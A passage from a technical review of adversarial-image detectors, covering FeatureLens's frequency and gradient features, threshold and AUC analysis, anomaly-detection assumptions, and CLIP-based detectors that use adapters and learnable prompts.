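Those nine features come from a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into wave patterns from coarse to fine. A smooth sky has mostly low frequencies, while sharp differences between neighbouring pixels produce high ones. FeatureLens divides the spectrum into low, middle and high bands and computes each band's share of the energy. It also measures the average strength of the high band and how concentrated its energy is. The remaining four features (entropy, skewness, kurtosis and contrast) describe the shape of the spectrum. An attack such as FGSM raises or lowers the values of neighbouring pixels almost independently, so it should increase the high band's share.

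*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) analysed PGD attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that their frequency content varied strongly with the dataset. A detector that learned from one dataset which frequency band to check may therefore check the wrong band on another.

Another 39 features describe brightness gradients, the differences between neighbouring pixels (not the classifier gradients that attackers use). FeatureLens computes them with Sobel filters, which compare the left side of a 3×3 patch with the right, and the top with the bottom, to find the steepness and direction of the change. Three features are the mean, standard deviation and entropy of the gradients, and the other 36 count how often each direction occurs. The steepness is zero on a flat patch, but if an attack shifts every pixel by eight steps, up or down at random, the typical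 steepness rises to about 39 and the directions scatter.

One feature measures the density of edges. Another measures texture through the average response of Gabor filters, which pick out stripes of a given width and direction. Noise can break up outlines and add fine texture, so it should change both features.

The last feature is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far an image's features z lie from those of n normal reference images, r₁ to rₙ. The standard formula for a single image is

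MMD²(z) = k(z, z) − (2/n) Σ k(z, rᵢ) + (1/n²) ΣΣ k(rᵢ, rⱼ)

where k measures the similarity of two feature vectors. With the common Gaussian choice of k, the first term is always 1 and the last is the same for every image, so only the average similarity to the reference images matters. The score is then the kernel density of Feinman and colleagues in another form, calculated from handcrafted features instead of a classifier's hidden layer.

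Yang and colleagues put all the features on a common scale and tried three classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), which separates clean from adversarial images with a curved boundary; a neural network with two small hidden layers; and XGBoost, which adds up the results of 100 shallow decision trees. XGBoost relied most on the middle band's share of the energy, the entropy of the spectrum and one of the 36 gradient directions. Dropping the 14 least useful features lowered performance by about 5%.

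### Results on known and unknown attacks

Yang and colleagues used 3,000 adversarial images and 3,000 clean ones for each of four attacks. Three were FGSM, PGD and CW, and the adversarial images for the fourth came from DAmageNet, a published collection based on ImageNet photographs. When training and testing used the same attack, detection accuracy ranged from 97.80% to 99.85%.

On unknown attacks, the lowest accuracy was 86.17%, for the neural network trained on CW and tested on DAmageNet. Yang and colleagues compared FeatureLens with two detectors that depend on the target classifier:

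- AaD (Attack as Detection) measures how much effort it takes to change the classifier's answer by attacking the incoming image. Adversarial images often lie close to a boundary between classes, so a second attack tends to need less effort.
- HSGL (Hamming Similarity with Graph Laplacian) records which of the classifier's units are active for each image and groups images with similar patterns.

On known attacks, AaD was 90% to 92% accurate and HSGL 98% to 99%. On unknown attacks, both averaged about 84% to 85%. HSGL's AUC also fell, from about 99% to about 84%, so it ranked the images less accurately.

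The study describes 16 transfer tests in which the training and test attacks never overlap, but with four attacks there are only 12 such pairs. The other four tests use a mixture of all the attacks, including the one used for training. Including these tests hardly changes the averages. For the SVM trained on PGD, average accuracy is 97.6% without the mixture and 97.3% with it.

### A good ranking with a misplaced threshold

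FeatureLens's worst accuracies come with high AUCs. The XGBoost version trained on CW was 89.84% accurate on DAmageNet, with an AUC of 99.25%. It still ranked the images well, but the threshold it had learned from CW was wrong for DAmageNet.

It is possible to calculate a minimum for what the misplaced threshold cost. When half the test images are adversarial, a given AUC guarantees that some threshold reaches an accuracy of at least

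1 − √((1 − AUC) / 2)

whatever the distribution of the scores. For an AUC of 99.25%, that is 93.9%, so a better threshold would have gained at least four percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of attacks, with all figures in per cent.

| Classifier | Training attack → test attack | Accuracy | AUC | Guaranteed accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | CW → DAmageNet | 89.84 | 99.25 | 93.9 |
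| Neural network | CW → DAmageNet | 86.17 | 99.19 | 93.6 |
| SVM | CW → DAmageNet | 88.79 | 97.97 | 89.9 |
| XGBoost | PGD → DAmageNet | 91.88 | 99.70 | 96.1 |
| XGBoost | PGD → CW | 91.60 | 99.80 | 96.8 |

The neural network's threshold lowered its score by at least seven points. The SVM's threshold lowered its score by at least about one point, so a weaker ranking may explain more of the SVM's errors.

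Accuracy doesn't show whether the errors were missed attacks or false alarms. If the XGBoost version flagged as few clean images here as in the CW test, nearly all of its errors were missed attacks, and it missed about a fifth of the DAmageNet images.

A developer could instead set the threshold using only clean images, as in feature squeezing, for instance at a level that flags 5% of them. With an AUC of 99.25%, that threshold must catch at least 85% of the DAmageNet images and would probably catch considerably more. If the AUC figures are sound, a developer could therefore fix much of FeatureLens's weakness on unknown attacks without knowing anything about them.

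### Could something other than the attacks explain the results?

Yang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a flat boundary can separate clean from adversarial images in their feature space. Their proof takes one clean image x and its adversarial copy x′, writes φ(x) and φ(x′) for their features, and places a boundary halfway between the two points:

w = φ(x′) − φ(x), b = −wᵀφ(x) − ½‖w‖²

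An image counts as adversarial when wᵀφ + b is positive. We can choose w and b to separate any two different points, but this gives each pair its own boundary, and a detector needs one boundary for all images. Suppose clean images score between −1 and 1 on some feature, one attack moves them to about 5, and another moves them to about −5. Each adversarial image is easy to separate from its original, but no single threshold separates both attacks from the clean images. So the case for FeatureLens depends on its experiments.

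Yang and colleagues write that they kept DAmageNet out of training and used it only for testing, but they also report results for detectors trained on it, so it is not the independent final test they imply. The individual transfer results can still be valid, since they name the training attack for each one.

DAmageNet is also less unusual than they suggest. They call its images "naturally adversarial", but *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) describes making them by attacking a network called VGG19. The attack takes repeated gradient steps, much as PGD does, but aims to draw the network's attention away from the object in the picture. The root mean square change over all values is 7.23 of the 255 steps, close to that of FGSM with a budget of 8/255. DAmageNet is therefore a fairly strong attack of a familiar kind, and a detector that handles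 it might still fail on fainter or more unusual attacks.

The main text of *FeatureLens* doesn't give the size of the FGSM, PGD or CW changes. It does give limits for an additional test on images designed to make vision-language models comply with malicious prompts. Accuracy in that test was 86.82% when changes were limited to 16/255 and 98.20% with no limit. Although 16/255 is twice the usual limit, accuracy was well below the 98% to 99.85% that FeatureLens achieved on PGD. The PGD images may have contained larger changes, but the additional test also used a different attack and far fewer images, which could also explain the difference.

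How the image files were prepared could matter even more, and the main text doesn't describe it. To attack an ImageNet photograph, researchers usually crop it, resize it to 224 by 224 pixels and save the result as a new file. DAmageNet's creators also cropped and resized its images. If the clean images in a study went through different steps, their frequencies and gradients would differ from those of the adversarial images even without an attack, because resizing smooths a picture and JPEG compression removes fine detail. A detector could learn that difference from one attack and find it in every other attack whose images were prepared the same way.

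*Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which also used ImageNet, FGSM and DAmageNet, cropped and normalised its clean and FGSM images in the same way. A stricter check would run clean images through the entire attack procedure with the perturbation budget set to zero. If the detector flagged them, it would be responding to how the files were prepared.

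One transfer result makes this check worthwhile. The XGBoost detector trained on CW was 99.35% accurate on PGD but only 89.84% accurate on DAmageNet. PGD and the DAmageNet attack work similarly, and CW differs from both, so one would expect the two accuracies to be close. If Yang and colleagues prepared their CW and PGD images in the same way, while DAmageNet came as finished files, that could explain the gap. So could a difference in how much the attacks changed the images.

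### Why do two studies disagree about CW?

FeatureLens's results on CW also conflict with those of two baselines that Krakover and colleagues tested, neither of which needs attack examples. One is the wavelet noise estimate, which worked well on FGSM but did no better than chance on CW. It separates fine detail from the coarser picture and estimates how much of the detail is noise, usually with

σ = median(|d|) / 0.6745

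where d stands for the finest detail values. The other baseline is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which takes the distance of each value from the median and reports the median of those distances.

Medians suit this task because a few sharp edges hardly affect them. Suppose seven detail values have sizes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 20 and 25, where the two large ones come from an object's outline. The median is 2. If an attack adds 6 to every value, the median rises to 8, but if it changes only the two large values, the median stays at 2. CW and DeepFool tend to concentrate their changes along edges, so they can leave the median almost unchanged.

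The other results fit this explanation. On FGSM images made to fool ResNet34, the wavelet baseline outperformed Krakover and colleagues' CLIP-based detector, A4D, which had an AUC of 94.70%. On BIM, whose perturbations are finer-grained, the baseline's AUC fell to 82.49%. On CW, both baselines had AUCs between 50% and 51% for all four target classifiers. By contrast, the XGBoost version of FeatureLens, trained only on PGD, had an AUC of 99.80% on CW.

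FeatureLens may use better measurements. Its averages and histograms include the edges that a median ignores, and its classifier can combine features to account for a picture's content. For example, a photograph of grass contains more fine detail than one of the sky, but an attack may change the balance between frequency bands in a way that grass does not. The combination learned from PGD's grain would still have to work for CW's changes along edges.

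The CW images may also have differed. An attacker can make CW produce larger changes by requiring the wrong class to lead by a wider margin. Krakover and colleagues used the attack's original settings on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are much smaller than ImageNet's. Differences in file preparation could also have made Yang and colleagues' CW images easier to detect.

Running the wavelet baseline on Yang and colleagues' CW images would help settle this. An AUC near 50% would suggest FeatureLens detects something the noise estimate misses. A high AUC would mean that the images contain much more grain than Krakover and colleagues' CW images, or that they were prepared differently from the clean ones.

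### Comparing a network with its compressed twin

Another recent detector also performs well on CW, using statistics from a network's features instead of the image itself. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, pair the target classifier with a copy retrained on images compressed with JPEG2000. As in feature squeezing, compression is meant to remove part of an attack. On CIFAR-10, under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.02 (about five of the 255 steps in pixel value), the original network was 62.72% accurate and the retrained copy 81.59%.

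Before deployment, the method builds an "identity" for each class in both networks:

1. It draws batches of clean images from the training and test sets and averages their features in the last layer before the output.
2. It measures how much the averages differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(a, b) = Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ), calculated in both directions and averaged.
3. It compares the two resulting sets of divergences with a Mann–Whitney U test, which tests whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution, and stores the p-value.
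4. It repeats the process 50 times, so the stored p-values describe how much clean batches of that class normally vary.

To check a new image, the method makes copies of it with added random noise and compares this small batch with every class. Each network produces a list of distances, one for each class. If V_R is the list from the original network and V_C the list from the compressed one, the score is

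P = ‖V_R − V_C‖₂

A high score means that the networks disagree about how the image relates to the known classes.

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 50-class ImageNet subset, and the method detected between 97.0% and 100% of the adversarial images. For CW, it detected 97.8% on CIFAR-10, 99.5% on CIFAR-100 and 97.1% on the ImageNet subset. The thresholds for the three datasets were 5, 8.3 and 8.7, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the method flagged none of the 10,000 clean test images.

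Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas set the CIFAR-10 threshold above the scores of those same images. This can be sound, because if the images had served no other purpose, a new clean image from the same source would exceed the highest of 10,000 scores only about once in 10,000 times. But the procedure for building the class identities also uses test images, which could make those images match the identities better than new ones would.

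Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas also write that they chose thresholds that "still give good results on the adversarial data". If they used the seven test attacks to judge those results, all seven count as known attacks. To test the claim that the method works on any attack, they could choose the thresholds using some of the attacks and measure detection on the rest.

The method caught every FGSM image on CIFAR-10, but at a perturbation budget of 0.02 the original network still classified 62.72% of them correctly. If the detection test used the same budget, most of the flagged images had not fooled the classifier. The detector may therefore respond to any altered pixels, including harmless camera noise. Ma and colleagues guarded against this by including noisy images in training, but Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas report no false positive rate for clean images with ordinary noise.

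## What does it mean to treat detection as anomaly detection?

A detector built without attack images can't have its boundary fitted to a particular attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that the boundary their CLIP-based detector draws around clean images should therefore keep out attacks of every kind. This is the idea behind anomaly detection, which looks for observations that depart from the normal, such as fraudulent payments or failing machines. The approach rests on assumptions about images and attacks that may not hold, and developers can describe a detector as anomaly detection without building it from clean images alone.

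### Drawing a boundary around clean images

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point where normal data are improbable. If p(x) is the probability density of clean images, the anomalies are

A = {x : p(x) ≤ τ}

The threshold τ depends on α, the share of clean images that the developer is willing to flag. The detector accepts the smallest region that contains at least 1 − α of the clean images and flags everything outside it. For a standard normal distribution and an α of 5%, that region runs from −1.96 to 1.96.

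Nobody knows p for natural images, so developers work with a score s(x) that should rise as the density falls:

1. Fit the score on clean images, for example as the distance from their average embedding.
2. Score a separate set of clean images, and place the threshold where only a share α of them exceed it.
3. Flag any new image whose score exceeds the threshold.

The second set should be separate because images used for fitting tend to score lower than new ones. It should also be large. With 200 images and an α of 5%, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, and the false positive rate on new images could easily be from 2.5% to 8%. With 10,000 images, the range narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4%.

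This procedure controls false alarms as long as future clean images resemble the earlier ones. It offers no control over missed attacks.

### What a 5% false positive rate leaves undetected

Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then 5% of them exceed 1.645, which becomes the threshold. If an attack raises every score by d, then

detection rate = Φ(d − 1.645) and AUC = Φ(d / √2)

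where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two random scores, and the difference between them varies more than either score alone.

| Shift in standard deviations | AUC | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 92% | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 98% | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

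When an attack shifts scores by two standard deviations, the detector has an AUC of 92% but misses more than a third of the attacked images. It catches 99% of them if the shift is four standard deviations.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, but the model still fits Vashagh and Razavi-Far's PGD results closely. From the AUCs of their pared-down and full detectors, it predicts detection rates of 74% and 93% respectively, almost exactly the rates they measured.

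An attack can also lower the scores. If it lowers them by two standard deviations, the AUC is 8% and the detector catches about one adversarial image in 8,000.

Clean-only detection therefore works only if clean images occupy a compact region of the representation and attacks, including ones nobody has tried yet, move images out of it.

### Are clean images compact?

Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption: most normal data fit into a small, bounded region, while anomalies may lie anywhere. They warn that normal data can vary a great deal. In medical data, healthy people often differ from one another as much as from patients. Photographs have the same problem, since the pixels of a cat photo and a street scene differ far more from each other than from those of their adversarial copies. The representation has to reduce this variation while preserving signs of the attack.

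False alarms fall mostly on unusual clean images. A detector fitted mainly to daytime photographs might flag 2% of those and half of the night-time ones, yet only 5% of clean images overall. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a generative model to the features inside a classifier and found that errors tended to occur where the generative model assigned low probability. They used this to detect adversarial images, images from outside the training distribution and ordinary test images that the classifier got wrong. Such an alarm is useful for deciding when to distrust a classifier, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked it.

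The boundary can also go out of date. Ruff and colleagues mention recording devices from different manufacturers and changes in lighting, either of which can make normal images look abnormal.

When an embedding has hundreds of dimensions, a "compact" set of clean images need not be concentrated near its centre. Krakover and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings lie on a thin shell around their average, at distances that vary little from image to image. A normal distribution in 768 dimensions behaves similarly. Its density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 27.7 standard deviations away, give or take one or two. A detector that measures distance from the centre would rate an image at the centre as the most normal, although clean images never occur there.

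Something like this may explain why generative models sometimes assign higher probability to images from outside the training data than to the training images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) recommends checking whether an image lies where samples usually fall, rather than where the density is high. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead attribute the failure to the models' poor density estimates. Under either explanation, a score fitted only to clean images can rank the wrong images as normal.

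### Do attacks push images out?

Krakover and colleagues measured the distance between the centres of the clean and attacked CLIP embeddings and found that it grew steadily with the attack's budget. This supports the premise, but only on average. An embedding can also move a long way and stay within the clean region, for instance by landing among images of the wrong class.

Kernel density narrows that region by comparing an image only with clean images of the class that the classifier chose. *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (2020) does the same with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, fitted to the features of each class's clean images.

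No such refinement helps if the encoder discards the detail that the attack changed. Suppose an encoder first shrinks the picture by replacing each block of four pixels with their average. An attack that changes the four values by +8, −8, +8 and −8 does not change the average. The clean and adversarial images then have identical embeddings, so no score computed from the embeddings can distinguish them, although a classifier that reads the full-size picture still receives the attack. Ruff and colleagues call such gaps "blind spots". Training an encoder to match pictures with captions may create them, because captions rarely depend on fine pixel detail.

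Ordinary damage to an image causes the opposite problem, false positives. Suppose a tenth of the clean images reaching a detector are heavily compressed, and compression raises their scores by two standard deviations. The detector then flags 64% of the compressed images, and its overall false positive rate rises from 5% to about 11%.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a classifier's errors on adversarial images and on randomly corrupted ones come from the same weakness. They recommend testing defences on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with added noise, blur and other common damage. *When Not to Classify* (2017) had already tested an early anomaly detector for attacks in a similar way on handwritten digits. The experimenters gave the clean images random noise with the same mean and variance as the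 changes made by FGSM, so that these images became harder to distinguish from attacks. They added none to CIFAR-10, reasoning that colour photographs are already noisy.

Developers can add blurred and compressed pictures to the clean set, but this widens the region the detector accepts. If the standard deviation of the scores grows from 1 to 1.5, a shift of 2 is only 1.33 standard deviations, and the detection rate falls from 64% to 38%.

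### Will an unknown attack do the same?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no method is guaranteed to beat chance without an assumption about which outside images matter. Intuitively, every score rates some images as normal, so a source that produces only those images defeats it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) likewise finds that one algorithm can learn to detect data from many different outside distributions only under certain conditions.

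Many classic anomaly detection methods, including kernel density estimation, seem to assume nothing about anomalies but implicitly treat them as spread evenly over the whole space, according to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020). An image drawn uniformly at random from all possible images looks like television static. This assumption fits adversarial images poorly, because one made with a budget of 8/255 is very close to a clean photograph.

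Attacks are a restricted set of images, because they have to change a classifier's answer while altering the image only slightly. Perhaps all such changes leave a trace in a good representation. The proofs don't rule this out, but the evidence has to come from experiments, which can only include attacks that already exist. Results on easy images also may not hold on harder ones. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that detectors of out-of-distribution images quickly approached random guessing as the tests moved to realistic, high-dimensional images.

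### Where the representation comes from, and where attack examples enter

Descriptions of detectors often conflate where the representation comes from with whether the developers used attack examples for training, tuning or selection. The representation may come from handcrafted features, the target classifier's own layers or a pre-trained encoder. Using a pre-trained encoder doesn't mean that a detector was developed without attack examples, and a detector that uses the target classifier's layers doesn't necessarily need them.

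*PASA* (2024) adds noise to an image and measures how far this changes the classifier's prediction and its attribution map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. It uses clean images to set the thresholds for flagging an image. Other detectors, such as the one in *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), use a newly trained network. That detector combines a small autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs its input, with an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that separates unusual points from the rest in few steps. Both parts learn from clean images alone.

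The table sorts these and some of the earlier detectors by what their developers report.

| Representation | Clean images only | Attack examples in tuning or selection | Attack examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | Wavelet noise estimate | – | FeatureLens |
| Target classifier | *PASA* | Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas | Kernel density with dropout, LID, Mahalanobis |
| Network trained for the detector | *Nowhere to Hide* | – | AED-PADA |
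| Pre-trained encoder | – | A4D | Zhang and colleagues, Vashagh and Razavi-Far |

A detector that followed the argument for CLIP as an anomaly detector would belong in the bottom-left cell, which is empty. Zhang and colleagues argue from the compactness of clean images but train on labelled adversarial ones. A4D comes closer because it fits its score to 200 clean images, but Krakover and colleagues used validation images that included attacks to choose its prompts and how to combine them.

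The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) reserves "unsupervised" for detectors that developers design and train with clean data only. Ruff and colleagues allow a few labelled anomalies in anomaly detection and note that these can improve detection considerably. But if the labelled examples represent all the anomalies that matter, they regard the task as ordinary classification.

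A detector is truly clean-only if its developers would have built the same one without access to any adversarial images, with the same weights, prompts, layers, threshold and score direction. They may use adversarial images only to measure the finished detector, and may not change it afterwards. They may still draw on what they have read about attacks, such as the fact that many of them resemble noise, but this helps much less than choosing between two prompts by their results on PGD.

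### CLIP as an inspector of visible defects

The CLIP-based anomaly detectors that came before this work look for things that people can see, such as scratches on metal parts or tumours in scans. Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *AnomalyCLIP*, wanted a detector for products and organs for which they had no training images. They argued that CLIP attends mostly to what an object is, and too little to whether it is damaged. Their remedy was a pair of learnable prompts that never name the object:

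normal: [V₁] … [V_E] [object]

abnormal: [W₁] … [W_E] [damaged] [object]

The V and W entries are trainable vectors, and the rest are ordinary words. An image's anomaly score is the abnormal prompt's share after the softmax, as with the dog and the cat. Because a scratch looks similar on a nut and on a plate, prompts learned from one set of products should work on another.

AnomalyCLIP also scores each small patch of the image separately to locate the defect. For this, Zhou and colleagues altered the encoder's attention mechanism so that each patch embedding mainly describes its own part of the image.

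The method is "zero-shot" in the sense that the detector uses no training images from the dataset on which it is tested. It does not train only on clean images, because its prompts are learned from another dataset with labelled anomalies and masks marking the defective pixels. The closest equivalent in adversarial detection is training on one attack and testing on another.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AA-CLIP* that CLIP's text encoder produces very similar embeddings for descriptions of normal and damaged versions of an object. They also showed photographs with obvious defects that CLIP matched more closely with the "normal" text. They call this "Anomaly Unawareness" and attribute it to CLIP's training on general pictures with little guidance about defects.

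The more two text embeddings overlap, the less an image's similarities to them can differ. If the embeddings have a cosine similarity of c, the difference is at most √(2 − 2c), which is 0.32 when c = 0.95 and 1.41 when the embeddings are at right angles. The softmax scale can enlarge a small difference, but it enlarges differences that favor the wrong text just as much.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore train small adapters in the text encoder first, with the image encoder frozen. An extra loss term, |⟨T_N, T_A⟩|², pushes the average normal and anomaly embeddings towards a right angle. They then freeze the text side and train adapters in the image encoder. Each adapter's output makes up only a tenth of what passes to the next layer, and the original features make up the rest. Ordinary adapters in the image encoder lowered the average image-level AUC from 69.3% to 53.4%, while adapters weighted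 this way raised it to 80.7%. Adding the text-side changes brought it to 83.3%.

### Should the image and text sides learn together?

When Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained both encoders in a single stage, the text embeddings of different objects tended to collapse together. In *AdaptCLIP*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a similar case with a direct comparison. They train an image adapter against fixed text embeddings and learn the prompts against fixed image embeddings, then average the two predictions. The table gives image-level AUC (%) on two sets of product photographs, MVTec and VisA.

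| Version | MVTec | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 91.1 | 82.1 |
| Learned prompts only | 92.2 | 82.9 |
| Image adapter only | 90.5 | 81.0 |
| Both, learned jointly | 89.3 | 81.6 |
| Both, learned alternately | 93.5 | 84.8 |

Joint learning did worse than using CLIP unmodified. Gao and colleagues explain that joint learning suits CLIP's original training because the dataset is vast, but overfits the small datasets available for defects. Some of the advantage of alternate learning may come from averaging two different predictions, which often helps by itself. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of alternating the learning.

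The first row also qualifies the finding about overlapping texts. With the prompts that Gao and colleagues used, unadapted CLIP ranked defective MVTec images as more anomalous than normal ones about nine times in ten. A defective image can be closer to "normal" than to "damaged", but by a smaller margin than images of sound products are. The ranking then still works, and a threshold set on clean images could use it.

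### From scratches to invisible changes

AnomalyCLIP's object-free prompts seem the easiest part to carry over to adversarial detection. A detector needs only one text for clean images and one for adversarial images, whatever the picture shows. It is less certain that different attacks have as much in common as scratches on different metals, because FGSM and CW alter images so differently.

The patch-level components are less suited to adversarial images. Gao and colleagues say their method benefits from assuming that anomalous pixels are mostly sparse. FGSM changes nearly every pixel, so a mask of the altered area would cover the whole image and leave no normal part to contrast with it.

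AdaptCLIP can also compare a product with a photograph of a defect-free one, matching each patch to the most similar patch in the photograph. Using one such photograph raised the image-level AUC on VisA from 84.8% to 90.5%. This works because two circuit boards of the same model look almost alike. For an arbitrary photograph, the only comparably close reference would be the clean original, which the detector doesn't have.

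Adversarial changes are also harder to describe in text than visible defects. People mention scratches and cracks in captions, but they can't describe a change they don't notice. If CLIP's texts barely separate sound products from visibly damaged ones, we have little reason to expect a ready-made phrase for adversarial changes. The image embedding may still shift, as Krakover and colleagues found, but then training has to link that shift to a text.

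The warning about joint learning may also apply here, because it is more about small training sets than about defects. Zhang and colleagues tune the image adapter and prompts of their fusion detector together on about 10,000 face images.

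## How is CLIP fine-tuned into a detector with an adapter and learnable prompts?

Both trainable parts of the fusion detector come from earlier work on ordinary image classification. The adapter, which adjusts the image embedding, comes from *CLIP-Adapter* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2021). The learnable prompts come from CoOp (Context Optimization), which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*. Both methods leave CLIP frozen and train a small number of new weights on labelled images. In *CLIPping the Deception*, Khan and Dang-Nguyen (2024) used each method separately to detect deepfakes, mostly images from generative models. Zhang and colleagues combined the two and trained them to separate clean from adversarial faces.

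### The image adapter

Suppose a photograph of a face arrives at the detector. The image encoder is the version of CLIP called ViT-L/14. It takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and passes them through 24 frozen layers. The result is an embedding f of 768 numbers, from which the adapter computes

A(f) = ReLU(f W₁) W₂

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of trainable weights. W₁ turns the embedding into a shorter list of numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₂ expands the list back to 768 numbers.

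The adapter can amplify a small shift that an attack causes in the embedding while leaving a clean face unchanged. Suppose one column of W₁ subtracts the embedding's second entry from its first. For a clean face with entries of 0.30 and 0.32, the result is −0.02, which ReLU sets to zero. If an attack moves the entries to 0.33 and 0.30, the result is 0.03 and passes through. W₂ can then multiply it by ten and add it to the entries where it moves the image closer to the text for adversarial images.

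Zhang and colleagues also write that the adapter learns "sparse convolution kernels" that amplify high-frequency responses. A convolution kernel slides over a grid of pixels or patches, but their formula contains only two matrices, which act on a single list of numbers, the image's embedding. The adapter can amplify any trace of the attack that survives in the embedding, but it has no access to the image itself.

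The next step blends the adapter's output with the original embedding:

f* = αA(f) + (1 − α)f

The detector uses CLIP's embedding unchanged when α is 0 and only the adapter's output when α is 1. A larger α gives the new task more influence, but makes the detector rely more on a small training set and less on what CLIP learned from 400 million pairs. Gao, Geng and colleagues measured the effect of α on two classification tasks, with a few labelled images per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

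| α | Textures (DTD) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.72 | 60.46 |
| 0.2 | 54.59 | 61.33 |
| 0.4 | 64.84 | 61.17 |
| 0.6 | 66.06 | 60.77 |
| 0.8 | 65.96 | 59.79 |
| 1.0 | 63.79 | 59.05 |

CLIP already handles everyday objects fairly well, so a light adjustment worked best on ImageNet, and a heavy one did worse than no adapter. Captions describe textures less often, and the best α for textures was 0.6. By that logic, a detector of adversarial changes should need a large α, because captions describe such changes even less often. But a large α also makes it easier for the adapter to fit the particular attacks in its training set. Zhang and colleagues don't report the value they used.

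The limit that α sets is also soft. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of f*, so only the ratio of its two parts matters, and training can make up for a small α by enlarging W₂.

### Does the last layer discard the evidence?

The adapter sits at the end of the image encoder, which may be a poor place to detect faint changes. In *AdaptPrompt*, Jiang, Alam and colleagues (2025) built a deepfake detector that also combines an adapter with learnable prompts on ViT-L/14. They argue that CLIP's last layers match images with text and suppress low-level detail in the process. To test this, they removed the encoder's last block, so the adapter received features from the block before it.

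With the adapter and prompts together, average precision rose from 97.40% to 98.60% and accuracy from 91.14% to 92.72%. (Average precision, like AUC, measures how well a detector ranks images without fixing a threshold.) The evidence is less uniform than Jiang and colleagues suggest, because with the adapter alone, average precision rose from 98.27% to 98.58% but accuracy fell from 92.50% to 91.29%.

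Adversarial images differ from clean ones in other ways than generated images do, so the result may not carry over to them. The experiment would be easy to repeat on the fusion detector, which uses the complete encoder according to its published description.

### The learnable prompts

On the text side, the detector needs one description of clean images and one of adversarial images. Before CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt, it looks up a vector for each word. In "a photo of a dog", the first four words contribute four vectors from a fixed vocabulary. CoOp replaces them with vectors that can take any value:

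[V]₁ [V]₂ … [V]_N [CLASS]

In the fusion detector, [CLASS] is the word "Clean" or "Adversarial". In the formula, both prompts share the same V vectors, so they differ only in that last word. The vectors start out random or as the vectors of real words, and training adjusts them until the text encoder's embeddings of the two prompts match the two kinds of image. The text encoder stays frozen, but gradients pass back through it to reach the vectors.

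Learned prompts can be much more effective than hand-written ones. With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp improved on hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets, and by more than 45 points on satellite pictures. However, people can't read the learned prompts. When Zhou, Yang and colleagues looked up the real words closest to their learned vectors, a few made sense, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for a dataset of pets, but the prompts as a whole did not. A developer therefore can't inspect a learned prompt to see whether it describes adversarial changes in general or just the grain that FGSM leaves.

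The number of vectors in a learned prompt can affect its accuracy on new kinds of images. Zhou, Yang and colleagues trained prompts on ImageNet photographs and tested them on four variants of the dataset, including sketches of the same objects. Prompts with 4 vectors were more accurate than prompts with 16 in 15 of the 16 comparisons. With one encoder, accuracy on sketches was 34.67% for the 4-vector prompt, 33.32% for a hand-written prompt and 32.74% for the 16-vector prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 24 vectors, and the size they report matches 16 vectors.

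*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) identifies a related weakness in CoOp, whose prompts overfit the classes seen in training and work less well with new class names. A detector always uses the same two class names, so it doesn't have this exact problem. A new attack changes the kind of image that belongs under "Adversarial", so the sketches are a closer comparison.

Zhang and colleagues give "This image is corrupted by {perturbation type}" as an example of a learnable template, but their formula has no place for a type of perturbation. They also write the text encoder as BERT, which is a separate language model. CLIP has its own text encoder, and BERT couldn't simply replace it, because BERT's embeddings weren't trained to match CLIP's image embeddings. *CLIP-Adapter* contains the same expression, so they probably took the notation from there.

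### From similarities to a decision

The detector now compares the image with both texts, just as CLIP compares a picture with "dog" and "cat". If the cosine similarity is 0.22 for "Clean" and 0.23 for "Adversarial", the adversarial share after the softmax is about 73%. Training minimises the cross-entropy, as it did for the detector network of Metzen and colleagues, here averaged over n images:

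L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

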